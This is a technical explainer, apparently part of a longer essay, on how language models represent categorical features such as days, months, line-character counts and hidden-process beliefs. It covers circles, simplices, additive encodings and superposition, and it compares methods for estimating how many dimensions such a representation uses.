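These experiments show that later layers use the circle to identify the problem's starting day, but not that they rotate it to find the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B and found a different method. To work out six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

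The best evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. When the researchers took the part that encodes the sum in "6+8=" and inserted it into a problem about months, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted the sum from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers from month problems to addition problems gave the predicted number, sometimes with an extra hundred, in more than 60% of cases, and never gave a month.

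Most of the addition takes place in 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. In these neurons, the model uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, even when it is adding days, months or hours. The calendar circle is present at the word for the starting day or month. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

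The calculation also changes how many values the model must distinguish. The sums 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but the model represents them differently, so the limit of eleven dimensions for twelve months does not apply to these sums. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and Mistral 7B may work differently, but their result makes it less likely that the need to do arithmetic is why models form calendar circles.

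### Words that share a season

Simpler models that do no arithmetic have the same circles. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trained word vectors on English Wikipedia using only how often pairs of words appear near each other, and the months still formed a circle.

As in the work of Nava and Wyart, the dot products of these vectors approximate excess co-occurrence, which Karkada and colleagues measure as

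(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. For months, they found that this measure depends mainly on the time between the two, so March and May have about the same value as August and October. This makes the matrix approximately circulant, and its axes are Fourier waves.

The slowest wave gets the most weight because nearby months co-occur most often. On a wave that completes one cycle a year, neighbouring months have nearly the same value, so their large similarities add up. On a fast wave, neighbouring months have opposite signs, so their similarities largely cancel.

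Karkada and colleagues found that the excess co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between months. Suppose it shrinks by a factor q with each month, and we add up the contributions from earlier and later years. The weight of wave n is then proportional to

1 / ((1 − q)² + 4q sin²(πn/12)).

If the excess halves with each month, the first circle has 43% of the variance. Its share rises towards 63% as q approaches 1 but can't exceed that. So this account predicts smaller circles as well as the visible one. However, word vectors with limited dimensions keep the strongest axes of the whole vocabulary and lose the weaker ones, which leaves a purer circle.

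In the most surprising experiment, the researchers removed the apparent source of the circle by altering the statistics so that every pair of months co-occurred exactly as often as expected by chance. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order.

The order of the months was also preserved in how often they appear with other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August, so each seasonal word carries some information about where the months belong. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the vectors can't store every pair separately, so they keep the broad patterns that many words share. Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes a pattern supported by hundreds of other words. Even the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words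 were enough to recover the circle, but number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The theory has some support from Gemma 2 2B, a modern language model whose activation vectors for the months form a circle similar to the predicted one. But the proofs cover only word vectors and can't explain how the circle changes from layer to layer. The word vector for "May" is out of place because "may" is also a common verb, and the researchers left that vector out when they found the axes. But Gemma can use the rest of the prompt to tell the two meanings apart, and the months become more circular as the activations pass through its layers.

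### Between Monday and Tuesday

The part of the circle between Monday and Tuesday might represent times between the two days. Engels and colleagues tested this by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early phrase was closer to Sunday than the late one was, and the late phrase was closer to Tuesday. They concluded that the model can place intermediate times on the circle.

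In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the test with more controls, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same shifts, but clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to the time of day, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation vector halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the circle's plane, in the direction that separates early from late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but almost entirely outside that plane.

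In a third experiment, the researchers moved the activation vector around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. The researchers take the layer 2 result as evidence for seven separate states, because earlier work suggests that small changes affect the output less near activation vectors that the model normally produces. They acknowledge that the reliability of this sign is uncertain, and that the scores for the names of the days account for a good part of the pattern.

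Sentences that were uncertain between two days didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activation vectors stayed close to the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence became less certain.

In ordinary web text, vectors for the same day scattered by about 0.65 times the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues then swapped the day in each excerpt for each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. Context therefore mostly shifted all seven days together, which changes only the offset.

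The days of the week are thus better described as seven points arranged in a circle than as a continuous variable. The points span the same number of dimensions either way, but the distinction matters for steering, because a point between two days may have no meaning for the model. It also removes one argument for treating the circle as irreducible, because a continuous spread of values around it would have lowered the mixture index below that of seven separate points.

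### A hundred and fifty values in six dimensions

Some features have so many ordered values that a separate dimension for each would be wasteful. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied one such feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. The feature is the number of characters already in the current line, which the model tracks to predict where the line will end in text with a limited line width.

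The researchers averaged the activation vectors at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 class means could span up to 149 dimensions, but six principal components contained 95% of their variance. In those six dimensions, the means followed a long, twisting curve. Ten latents from a dictionary similar to an SAE represented the curve. Each latent was active over a range of counts, and usually two were active at a time.

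To check that the model relies on these six dimensions, the researchers replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count, in those dimensions only. This changed where the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions also made line-break predictions much worse, with little effect on other predictions.

A linear readout predicted the count well from the layer 1 activations, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). A curve that twists through six dimensions can still advance steadily along one of them, so this fit doesn't show that the count lies along a single direction.

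The extra dimensions make neighbouring counts easier to tell apart. On a straight line, 150 counts must either sit very close together or extend very far from the origin, and these networks rescale activation vectors to a similar length, which makes large differences in length hard to use. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts further apart without making the vectors longer. Adding more circles relieves the same crowding in the earlier example of 100 values on a circle.

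Gurnee and colleagues explain the bends with a simplified model in which the counts form a closed loop. Ideally, each count is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This would take many dimensions, and the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest Fourier waves. With five dimensions, it keeps the offset and the first two circles. The curve goes around the second circle twice for every turn around the first, so it bends more than a plain circle.

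Cutting off the faster waves causes ringing, in which similarity falls with distance but can then rise again. On two circles of equal size, the cosine between two points separated by an angle θ on the first circle is (cos θ + cos 2θ)/2. It falls from 1 to zero at 60 degrees, reaches −0.56 at about 104 degrees, and returns to zero at 180 degrees. The researchers saw the same pattern in the similarities between counts in Claude. Counts have a beginning and an end, and the model represents small ones more finely than large ones, but Fourier waves still explained nearly as much of the variance as the principal components did, falling short by at most 10%.

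The model also uses the extra dimensions to compare the current count with the width of the line. If both numbers lay along one direction, a dot product would multiply them, and the result would keep growing instead of peaking where they match. On a circle, the dot product of two points is largest when their angles are equal. Some of the model's components rotate one curve relative to the other so the peak comes just before the line is full. Several components with different rotations together estimate how much room is left.

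Similar curves appear for other ordered features. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes that, in general, the cosine between the activation vectors of nearby values falls as the distance between the values grows. Under this rule, the shape in activation space matches the structure of the feature. The paper examines colours, dates and years, and Gurnee and colleagues note that in three dimensions all three follow a curve like the seam of a baseball.

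Years do not repeat, so Karkada and colleagues derive an open curve for them instead of a circle. The curve is built from waves that need not complete a whole number of cycles over the range of years. The word vectors for the years from 1700 to 2020 follow this curve closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that how often they appear with other years no longer depends only on the time between them.

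The number of dimensions in such a curve depends on how finely the model must distinguish the values. Claude also tracks how many characters still fit on the line, and Gurnee and colleagues examined this feature for values below 40. With this shorter range, two principal components captured 92% of the variance in the outputs of the model components that represent it.

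## How many dimensions do several categorical features need together?

The counts so far are for one categorical feature, but an activation vector usually has to represent several. For example, the phrase "a Tuesday in March" gives a day of the week and a month, and there are 7 × 12 = 84 such combinations. Averaging the activation vectors for each combination gives 84 means, which can span up to 83 dimensions.

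The 84 means for combinations of day and month span far fewer dimensions if the day and the month make separate contributions that add up. Suppose the mean for day i and month j is b + uᵢ + vⱼ, where b is the offset. The difference between any two means is then a difference between day vectors plus a difference between month vectors. The day differences span at most 6 dimensions and the month differences at most 11, so all 84 means fit into 17 dimensions. In general, n features with k₁, …, kₙ values need at most (k₁ − 1) + … + (kₙ − 1) dimensions if their contributions add. If every combination of values has its own corner of a simplex, the features need k₁k₂…kₙ − 1 dimensions.

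The other 66 dimensions hold interactions between the day and the month. We can write any set of 84 means as b + uᵢ + vⱼ + wᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is the part that the separate contributions leave unexplained. We can choose the terms so that the interaction vectors add to zero across the months for each day and across the days for each month. The 6 × 11 = 66 interaction vectors for six of the days and eleven of the months then determine the rest, so the interactions span at most 66 dimensions. With the 17 dimensions for the separate contributions, the total is at most 83.

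The gap grows quickly with the number of features. Three features with twelve values each take 33 dimensions if their vectors add, and 1,727 if every combination has its own corner of a simplex. Four such features take 44 or 20,735 dimensions, and Gemma-2B's activation vectors have only 2,048. Adding also saves dimensions when each feature uses fewer than k − 1. If the days and the months each lie on a circle, their sum takes 4 dimensions, and interactions between the coordinates of the two circles can take up to 4 more.

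Word vectors offer one reason to expect addition. In an analogy such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", the vectors for the four words form a rough parallelogram. Karkada and colleagues cite a proof by Korchinski and others that this happens if a few discrete properties, such as gender and royalty, drive which words occur together and are only weakly correlated.

### What a rectangle cannot separate

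Suppose a museum stays open late at weekends and in summer, but not on summer weekends. This rule is an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present. If the features' vectors add, their four combinations form a parallelogram, and we can choose coordinates that make it a square, with "neither" at (0, 0), "weekend" at (1, 0), "summer" at (0, 1) and "both" at (1, 1).

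No linear readout can compute the museum's rule here. The two diagonals of the square have the same midpoint, so in any linear readout the scores for "neither" and "both" add up to the same total as the scores for "weekend" and "summer". But under the rule, the first two scores must be below the threshold and the other two above it, which would make the second total larger.

A third dimension removes the problem. If we move "both" to (1, 1, 1) and give the other corners a third coordinate of zero, the four points form a tetrahedron. The readout x + y − 2z is then 1 for "weekend" and for "summer" and 0 for the other two combinations. The third coordinate is an interaction, because it is nonzero only when both features are present.

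The two-dimensional arrangement still allows many other rules. A readout of x + y with a threshold of 1.5 detects summer weekends, and one with a threshold of 0.5 detects any day in summer or on a weekend. The square also keeps all the information that exclusive-or requires. A hidden unit that outputs x + y − 1 when this is positive, and zero otherwise, supplies the missing third coordinate. So a network can store the two features additively and compute an interaction only in the layer that needs it.

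### Shattering dimensionality

Neuroscientists have studied the same trade-off in the brain. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) reports that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. Such a neuron adds a dimension only if it mixes them nonlinearly. If its activity is proportional to x + y, where x and y are two aspects of the task, it adds only what a readout of x and y could already compute. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* makes this distinction and adds that recordings have found few neurons that mix purely linearly.

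Shattering dimensionality is the number of ways a linear readout can divide a set of conditions into two groups. In practice, researchers often measure it by averaging a linear classifier's accuracy over all divisions into equal groups. For yes-or-no features without noise, we can count exactly how many divisions the readout can make. It can make every possible division when the conditions form a simplex, but in the additive arrangement the share it can make falls quickly as features are added.

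| Yes-or-no features | Combinations | Dimensions, additive | Dimensions, simplex | Possible divisions | Divisions allowed by the additive arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 127 | 51 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 15 | 32,767 | 940 |

The additive arrangement generalizes better. Suppose we train a readout to detect weekends using only dates outside summer. On the square, the step from weekday to weekend is the same in both seasons, so the readout also works in summer. On a regular tetrahedron, the two steps are perpendicular, so the readout gives summer weekdays and summer weekends the same score.

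Neuroscientists call a variable abstract if a readout trained under some conditions also works under others. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) argue that abstraction helps with new situations because it reduces the number of dimensions. They note that abstract representations typically have as many dimensions as there are variables. But in the hippocampus, the prefrontal cortex and simulated networks, they found that several variables were abstract at once and that a linear classifier could still decode many others.

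The two properties are compatible because a square can be slightly bent. If we raise "neither" and "both" by a height h and lower the other two corners by h, the figure is flat when h is 0 and a regular tetrahedron when h is ½. At h = 0.2, a weekend readout trained outside summer, with its threshold at 0.5, scores summer weekdays at 0.08 and summer weekends at 0.92, so it still generalizes well. A readout along the third axis computes the exclusive-or, although the gap between its scores is 0.4, compared with 1 for either feature. The slightly bent square and the regular tetrahedron both have three dimensions, so a dimension count cannot distinguish them.

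A task can also change how many dimensions the brain uses. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that activity there at first encoded all the available variables and used as many dimensions as possible. Once the animals had learned that an exclusive-or of variables predicted the outcome, the activity used fewer dimensions, and a readout for the exclusive-or generalized better across conditions. We would expect this if a useful interaction gets its own dimension while the others fade. Signals about reward or movement could produce the same effect, so the researchers ran a second experiment to rule these out.

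### Why a hierarchy saves nothing

A hierarchy does not offer a similar saving, even though it describes each value in two parts. Suppose a model represents four classes of animal with five species in each. The four classes take 3 dimensions, and each class needs 4 more to distinguish its species. The total is 3 + 4 × 4 = 19, the same number that 20 unrelated species would need.

The same is true of any tree. Each split into c branches adds c − 1 dimensions, and the total over all splits is the number of end points minus one. The levels may occupy perpendicular subspaces, as they roughly do in Gemma's output layer, but this divides up the 19 dimensions without adding any. The 19 dimensions for the species already include the 3 for the class, because the species determines the class.

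The additive scheme saves dimensions only when the same distinction recurs across classes. If the second feature were one of five sizes instead of the species, the difference between small and large could be the same vector for mammals and birds, and the two features would need 3 + 4 = 7 dimensions. To fit the 20 species into 7 dimensions, a model would have to reuse four dimensions in every class. The step from dog to cat might then equal the step from robin to owl, and a readout could identify a dog only by combining its position in those four dimensions with its class.

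### Uncertain values

A model often has to represent a category whose value it can't determine. If the text so far doesn't determine the day of the week, it is useful to represent a probability for each day. Each possible set of probabilities is a point in a simplex with seven corners, where each corner represents certainty about one day.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, contain such simplices. They generated text with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. The tokens give only partial evidence about the state. An ideal observer who knows the rules can keep a probability for every hidden state, called a belief state, and update it after each token:

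η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT).

Here η is the row of probabilities before the token. Each token has its own matrix T, whose entry (i, j) is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits that token and moves to state j.

One of these processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. With one choice of settings, an observer who starts with equal probabilities for the hidden states assigns them probabilities of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) after reading A. A second A changes these to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13). If the second token is B instead, they become (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The belief states for all possible texts form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle.

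The transformer received only the tokens as input, and its activation vectors had 64 dimensions. The researchers used linear regression to find a two-dimensional plane in the last layer in which the activations reproduced the fractal. The match was still good when they fitted the plane to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to the texts, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

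In a second process, every third bit is the exclusive-or of the two random bits before it. Its 36 belief states lie in a four-dimensional simplex. Shai and colleagues could not recover the arrangement of these states from any single layer, but they could when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. They explain that two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token and differ only for later tokens, so the model can drop the distinction before the output. Counting dimensions at one layer can therefore miss part of a feature that the model represents.

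Regression finds a plane that contains the belief states, but it doesn't show that the rest of the activation space is unused. The processes also had only three to five hidden states. For ordinary language, the simplex of belief states would have more dimensions than the activation vector, so a network could represent it only in compressed form.

### Five processes at once

A network can compress its beliefs about independent hidden processes by representing each belief separately and adding the representations. Suppose there are two such processes with two states each, and the probability of being in state 1 is p for the first and q for the second. The joint probabilities are pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). Together they give a point on a curved surface inside a three-dimensional tetrahedron. The pair (p, q) identifies that point and ranges over a square, so two dimensions are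 enough.

The additive scheme's two dimensions are not enough if the processes are correlated. Two processes that are always in the same state, with each state equally likely, have the joint probabilities (½, 0, 0, ½). Two independent processes with equally likely states have (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). In both cases p = q = ½, so the additive scheme represents both by the centre of the square and cannot distinguish them.

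In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which scheme transformers learn. Their training data came from five hidden processes running in parallel. Three were copies of Mess3, and two were "Bloch Walks", whose belief states lie in a disc instead of a triangle. At every step, each Mess3 process emitted one of three symbols and each Bloch Walk emitted one of four. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations of symbols had its own token, so nothing in a token revealed that it had five parts.

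Each process has a belief state with two dimensions, so the additive scheme needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while the joint scheme needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. To compare the schemes with a trained model, the researchers counted how many principal components it takes to account for 95% of the variance in the model's activation vectors. The count would be 10 under the additive scheme and 135 under the joint scheme, where many of the 242 dimensions carry little variance.

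An untrained network used about 100 components, and the number fell to 11 during training. The main model's activation vectors had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint scheme, but networks with up to 480 dimensions gave similar results. The result also held for texts of 8, 33 and 101 tokens.

The five categories of symbol are the most direct test of the formula for adding categorical features. They have 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 values, so the formula gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 dimensions, compared with 431 for 432 unrelated tokens. The matrix that assigns each token its initial vector had about 12 non-negligible singular values. The network had therefore split the tokens into their five parts before its first layer.

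The form of the output helps explain this. When the processes are independent, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, a network can predict all 432 tokens by giving each one the sum of five scores, one for each symbol.

The researchers also checked whether the processes had separate subspaces. They varied the symbols of one process at a time, held the others fixed, and counted the components that accounted for 95% of the resulting variance. The five counts added up to 14, compared with 12 for all the data together. The subspaces therefore shared few dimensions, but they weren't necessarily perpendicular, since even two lines 10 degrees apart span two dimensions. The angles between the subspaces are better evidence of whether they were perpendicular, and the overlap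 between the two leading components for different processes dropped markedly during training.

The additive scheme doesn't require full independence. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the five processes in a chain, so that symbols from earlier processes influenced how later ones behaved. Since each token reveals all five symbols, an observer can still update the five belief states separately. The network again needed about 10 dimensions.

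The researchers then made the additive scheme inaccurate by replacing some tokens at random. A replaced token carries no information about any of the five processes, but the observer doesn't know which tokens were replaced. Any reason to doubt one part of a token is therefore a reason to doubt the other parts. This makes the five belief states correlated, so the best predictions need interactions between them.

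At every noise level, the networks first settled near 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near 10 when the researchers replaced up to 5% of the tokens. With more noise, they slowly began to use more dimensions, but even with half the tokens replaced, the distribution of variance across dimensions looked more like the additive prediction than the joint one.

The researchers conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward separating the world into parts, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate. The early stage is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a network with no bias toward either scheme could also pass through it. The separate contributions probably improve predictions much more than the interactions do, and gradient descent tends to learn the largest improvements first.

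Recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, gave less clear results. One with 32 dimensions needed 10 components, like the transformers, but one with 64 dimensions needed about 16. In all these experiments, the data came from a few separable processes. Days, months and animals in ordinary text do not, so the results make it plausible that a large language model adds its categories but do not measure how often it does.

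### Packing subspaces

Adding features keeps the total number of dimensions small for a few categories, but a language model has to handle thousands. If every category has twelve values and its own perpendicular subspace of 11 dimensions, only 186 categories fit into Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. If each category is a circle instead, which takes two dimensions, 1,024 fit.

A network can store more features if their subspaces overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works as long as few features are present at once. Engels and colleagues extend the idea from single directions to subspaces. They call two subspaces δ-orthogonal if the absolute cosine between any unit vector in one and any unit vector in the other is at most δ. They prove that the number of mutually δ-orthogonal subspaces that fit into d dimensions can grow exponentially with d.

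The construction starts from a large set of nearly perpendicular vectors and groups them into bundles of r, each spanning a subspace. Bundles can overlap more than individual vectors do, because the small cosines between vectors can add up when the vectors in a bundle are combined. If the cosines between individual vectors are at most s, the proof limits the cosine between bundles to rs / (1 − rs). With s = 0.05, the limit is 0.11 for bundles of two and 0.43 for bundles of six. For bundles of eleven, the limit is above 1, so the proof guarantees nothing.

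As a result, the exponent in the number of subspaces that Engels and colleagues guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/r². They also prove a far higher upper limit. They suggest that if the guaranteed number is close to the true maximum, models have a strong incentive to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

But the guaranteed number is probably far too low. To keep the cosines between 11-dimensional bundles below 0.3, s must be at most about 0.021. Fewer than 21,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions can meet that condition, enough for fewer than 1,900 bundles. Choosing whole subspaces at random works much better. The largest cosine between two random 11-dimensional subspaces is usually about 0.14, and the probability that it exceeds 0.3 is less than 1 in 10 billion. A set of 100,000 subspaces has about 5 billion pairs, so some choice of subspaces must keep every pair within the 0.3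 limit.

Interference between features isn't a clear reason to use small subspaces either. Suppose m other categories are present, and each adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction. Together they act like noise with a standard deviation of √(m/d) along any direction we read, whether each category occupies 2 dimensions or 11. With 50 categories present in 2,048 dimensions, this is 0.16. With that much noise, we would read the wrong month about 10% of the time if the months were on a circle of radius 1, but less than once in 50,000 times if they were at the corners of a regular simplex of the same radius.

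The number of categories a model can represent is therefore limited mainly by how many are present at once. The sum of k − 1 over all its categories can far exceed d if a typical text involves only a few dozen of them. With 500 present at once, the noise in this example would rise to 0.49, and the readout would be wrong about a third of the time even on the simplex.

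## How is the dimension of a category measured in a trained model?

Seven estimated class means almost always span six dimensions because of the sampling noise described earlier, even if the true means lie on a line. Measuring the dimension of a category therefore requires finding which of the k − 1 dimensions are more than noise, and then which of those the model relies on.

Suppose the true means for the days of the week lie on a line, 1 unit apart, and individual activation vectors lie about 10 units from their class mean, scattered evenly over 2,048 dimensions. If we average the activations from 50 texts for each day, each estimated mean is off by about 10/√50, or 1.4 units. This error is larger than the distance between neighbouring days, and nearly all of it is perpendicular to the line.

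### Singular values and shuffled labels

To measure how far the seven estimated means extend in each direction, we first subtract their average from each one and stack the results as the rows of a 7 × 2,048 matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a sequence of perpendicular directions, each capturing as much of the remaining spread as possible. Each direction's squared singular value, λ, is the sum of the means' squared distances from their average along that direction.

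The true means would give λ = 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 28 for the first direction and zero for the others. Noise adds about 10²/50 = 2 to each of the six values, so the estimated means give about 30, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2.

Shuffling the labels shows which of these values could come from noise alone. The researcher randomly reassigns the seven day labels among the 350 texts, recomputes the means and their singular values, and repeats this many times. In the example, every shuffle gives six values of about 2, with the first slightly larger than the rest. With the original labels, only the value of 30 is well above those from the shuffles, so the estimate is one dimension.

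This test can miss small dimensions. The noise values in the example range from about 1.8 to 2.2, so a second real dimension that added only 0.1 would be invisible. With 5,000 texts per day, noise adds 0.02 and the same dimension is easy to see. The estimated dimension can therefore rise with sample size even though the model stays the same.

A dimension that passes the test may also be unrelated to the category. Shuffling labels rules out sampling noise, but with enough texts, seven unrelated nouns would probably pass in all six dimensions too. The test therefore still needs a comparison with unrelated words.

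Some researchers keep as many directions as it takes to account for a fixed share of the total. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) sets this share at 98% to find the subspace in which Llama-3-8B represents 34 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. In our example, the same threshold would keep all six dimensions with 50 texts per day, but only one with 5,000. The paper also tests its subspace by swapping the subspace's contents between prompts, which redirects the model's predictions towards the other relation.

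### Split halves

Splitting the texts cancels the noise instead of estimating its size. The researcher divides the texts for each day into two random halves and computes two matrices of centred means, M₁ and M₂. Each singular direction of M₁ comes with a list u of seven weights, one per day, and the researcher uses these weights to compute

(uᵀM₁) · (uᵀM₂).

If the pattern of differences in u is real, the two vectors point the same way and their dot product is close to the true λ. If it is noise, the errors in the two halves are independent, so the dot product averages zero. In the example, the first direction gives about 28, and the other five give values within about 0.1 of zero, some of them negative.

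However, this check cannot remove an error that both halves share. If most of the texts about Monday are also about work, the difference between work and leisure appears in both halves and counts as part of the day.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio summarizes all the squared singular values in one number:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If r of the values are equal and the others are zero, the ratio is r, so it is 1 for a line, 2 for a circle and k − 1 for a regular simplex. In the earlier example, where the days lie on three circles of different sizes, the values are 1.354, 1.354, 0.542, 0.542, 0.304 and 0.304. Their sum is 4.4 and the sum of their squares is 4.44, so the ratio is 19.36/4.44, or about 4.4. This is less than six, the number of dimensions the means span, because the smaller circles count for less.

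Noise raises the estimated ratio. For the days on a line, the true ratio is 1, but the estimate is 1.7 with 50 texts per day and 5.1 with five. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out that existing estimates of the ratio are biased when data are limited and proposes corrected versions, one of which also corrects for noise.

Even a perfect estimate of the ratio doesn't determine the shape. A ratio of 2 could come from a circle or from one dimension with λ = 1 and five with λ = 0.088. The ratio also changes if we stretch the space.

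The measured dimension also depends on which vectors are used. Bafna and colleagues took the differences between the vectors for translations of the same concept and measured the effective dimension of the space they span. It grew with the number of languages, up to half the available dimensions. The k − 1 limit on class means does not apply to these differences, because each pair of words also differs in ways that do not reflect a general difference between their languages.

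### Probe accuracy at each rank

A researcher can also measure how many dimensions a probe needs. The researcher uses a training set to find the best subspace of r dimensions, trains a classifier on the r coordinates, and measures its accuracy on new texts. Repeating this for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a curve of accuracy against r, and the estimate is the value of r where the curve levels off. Testing on new texts matters because a classifier can always use extra dimensions to fit noise in its training data.

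The curve depends heavily on how much the activation vectors scatter. Suppose the seven days are the corners of a regular simplex of radius 1, which has six equally important dimensions. We can project the days onto a line so that they are evenly spaced, or onto a plane so that they form a heptagon. The table shows the accuracy of choosing the nearest mean on that line, in that plane and in the full space.

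| Noise in each dimension (standard deviation) | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 79% | over 99.9% |

With little noise, the curve levels off after one or two dimensions, even though the means form the same simplex in both rows. So the method can show that a few dimensions are enough to identify the value, but not that the means occupy only those dimensions.

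Adding dimensions can also lower a score. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) measured how well language models separate literal from figurative uses of nouns. In later layers, a single direction gave an AUROC of about 0.9, and larger subspaces scored lower. The paper concludes that models compress the distinction into one direction. But the means of two classes differ along only one direction anyway, so more dimensions could help only if the classes also differ in some way besides their means.

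*Beyond Language* (2026) restricted a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to ten dimensions, chosen from the average activations for each concept. The probe was 71.9% accurate, 18 points better than with the full activation vector. A separate score measures how closely similarities between activation vectors follow the concepts. It rose from 0.265 with one dimension to 0.354 with five, but only to 0.374 with 17. The first five dimensions therefore contain most of what this score measures, though the other twelve might still help tell particular concepts apart.

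### Distributed alignment search

All these methods describe recorded activations, so they cannot identify which dimensions the model relies on. Engels and colleagues tested whether the model relies on a circle for the days of the week by intervening on it, but they had to choose the plane first. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace from how changing the activations in it affects the output.

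To apply DAS to the days, a researcher would take pairs of prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Two days from Friday is". If P is the projection onto a candidate subspace, the swap replaces the first prompt's activation vector with

h′ = h₁ + P(h₂ − h₁).

The swap replaces the first prompt's coordinates inside the subspace with the second prompt's and leaves everything else unchanged. If the subspace holds the starting day, the answer should change from Wednesday to Sunday. DAS starts with a random subspace of a chosen size and measures how far the outputs are from the predicted answers over many pairs. It then adjusts the subspace by gradient descent to reduce that distance, while the model's weights stay fixed. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

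Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to explain why the search should extend beyond individual neurons. The network has two neurons and outputs "true" only if both inputs are 1, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two. The neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the inputs (1, 1). The network outputs "true" if the sum of the two values exceeds 1.8.

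If we copy the first neuron's value from the second run into the first run, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false". If we instead rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, replace the first coordinate with the one from the second run, and undo the rotation, the neurons' values become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the output becomes "true", as it should when both inputs are 1.

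The researchers then studied a larger network that had learned to decide whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that both pairs contained equal objects or both contained unequal ones. They looked for two yes-or-no variables, each indicating whether one of the pairs was equal. In the first layer, which had 16 neurons, accuracy was 88% with one dimension per variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used for the search. In the second layer, even eight dimensions gave 57%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

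The class means of a yes-or-no variable span only one dimension, yet one dimension was not enough here. The network might encode equality partly in ways that don't show up in the means, as in the earlier example with coinciding means. But a larger subspace also gives the search more freedom to find something that works, and two eight-dimensional subspaces together take up the entire layer.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained, random networks that performed at chance on the task. DAS failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A large enough space contains random structure that DAS can exploit, so a result from a large model needs to be checked against an untrained copy and on new prompts.

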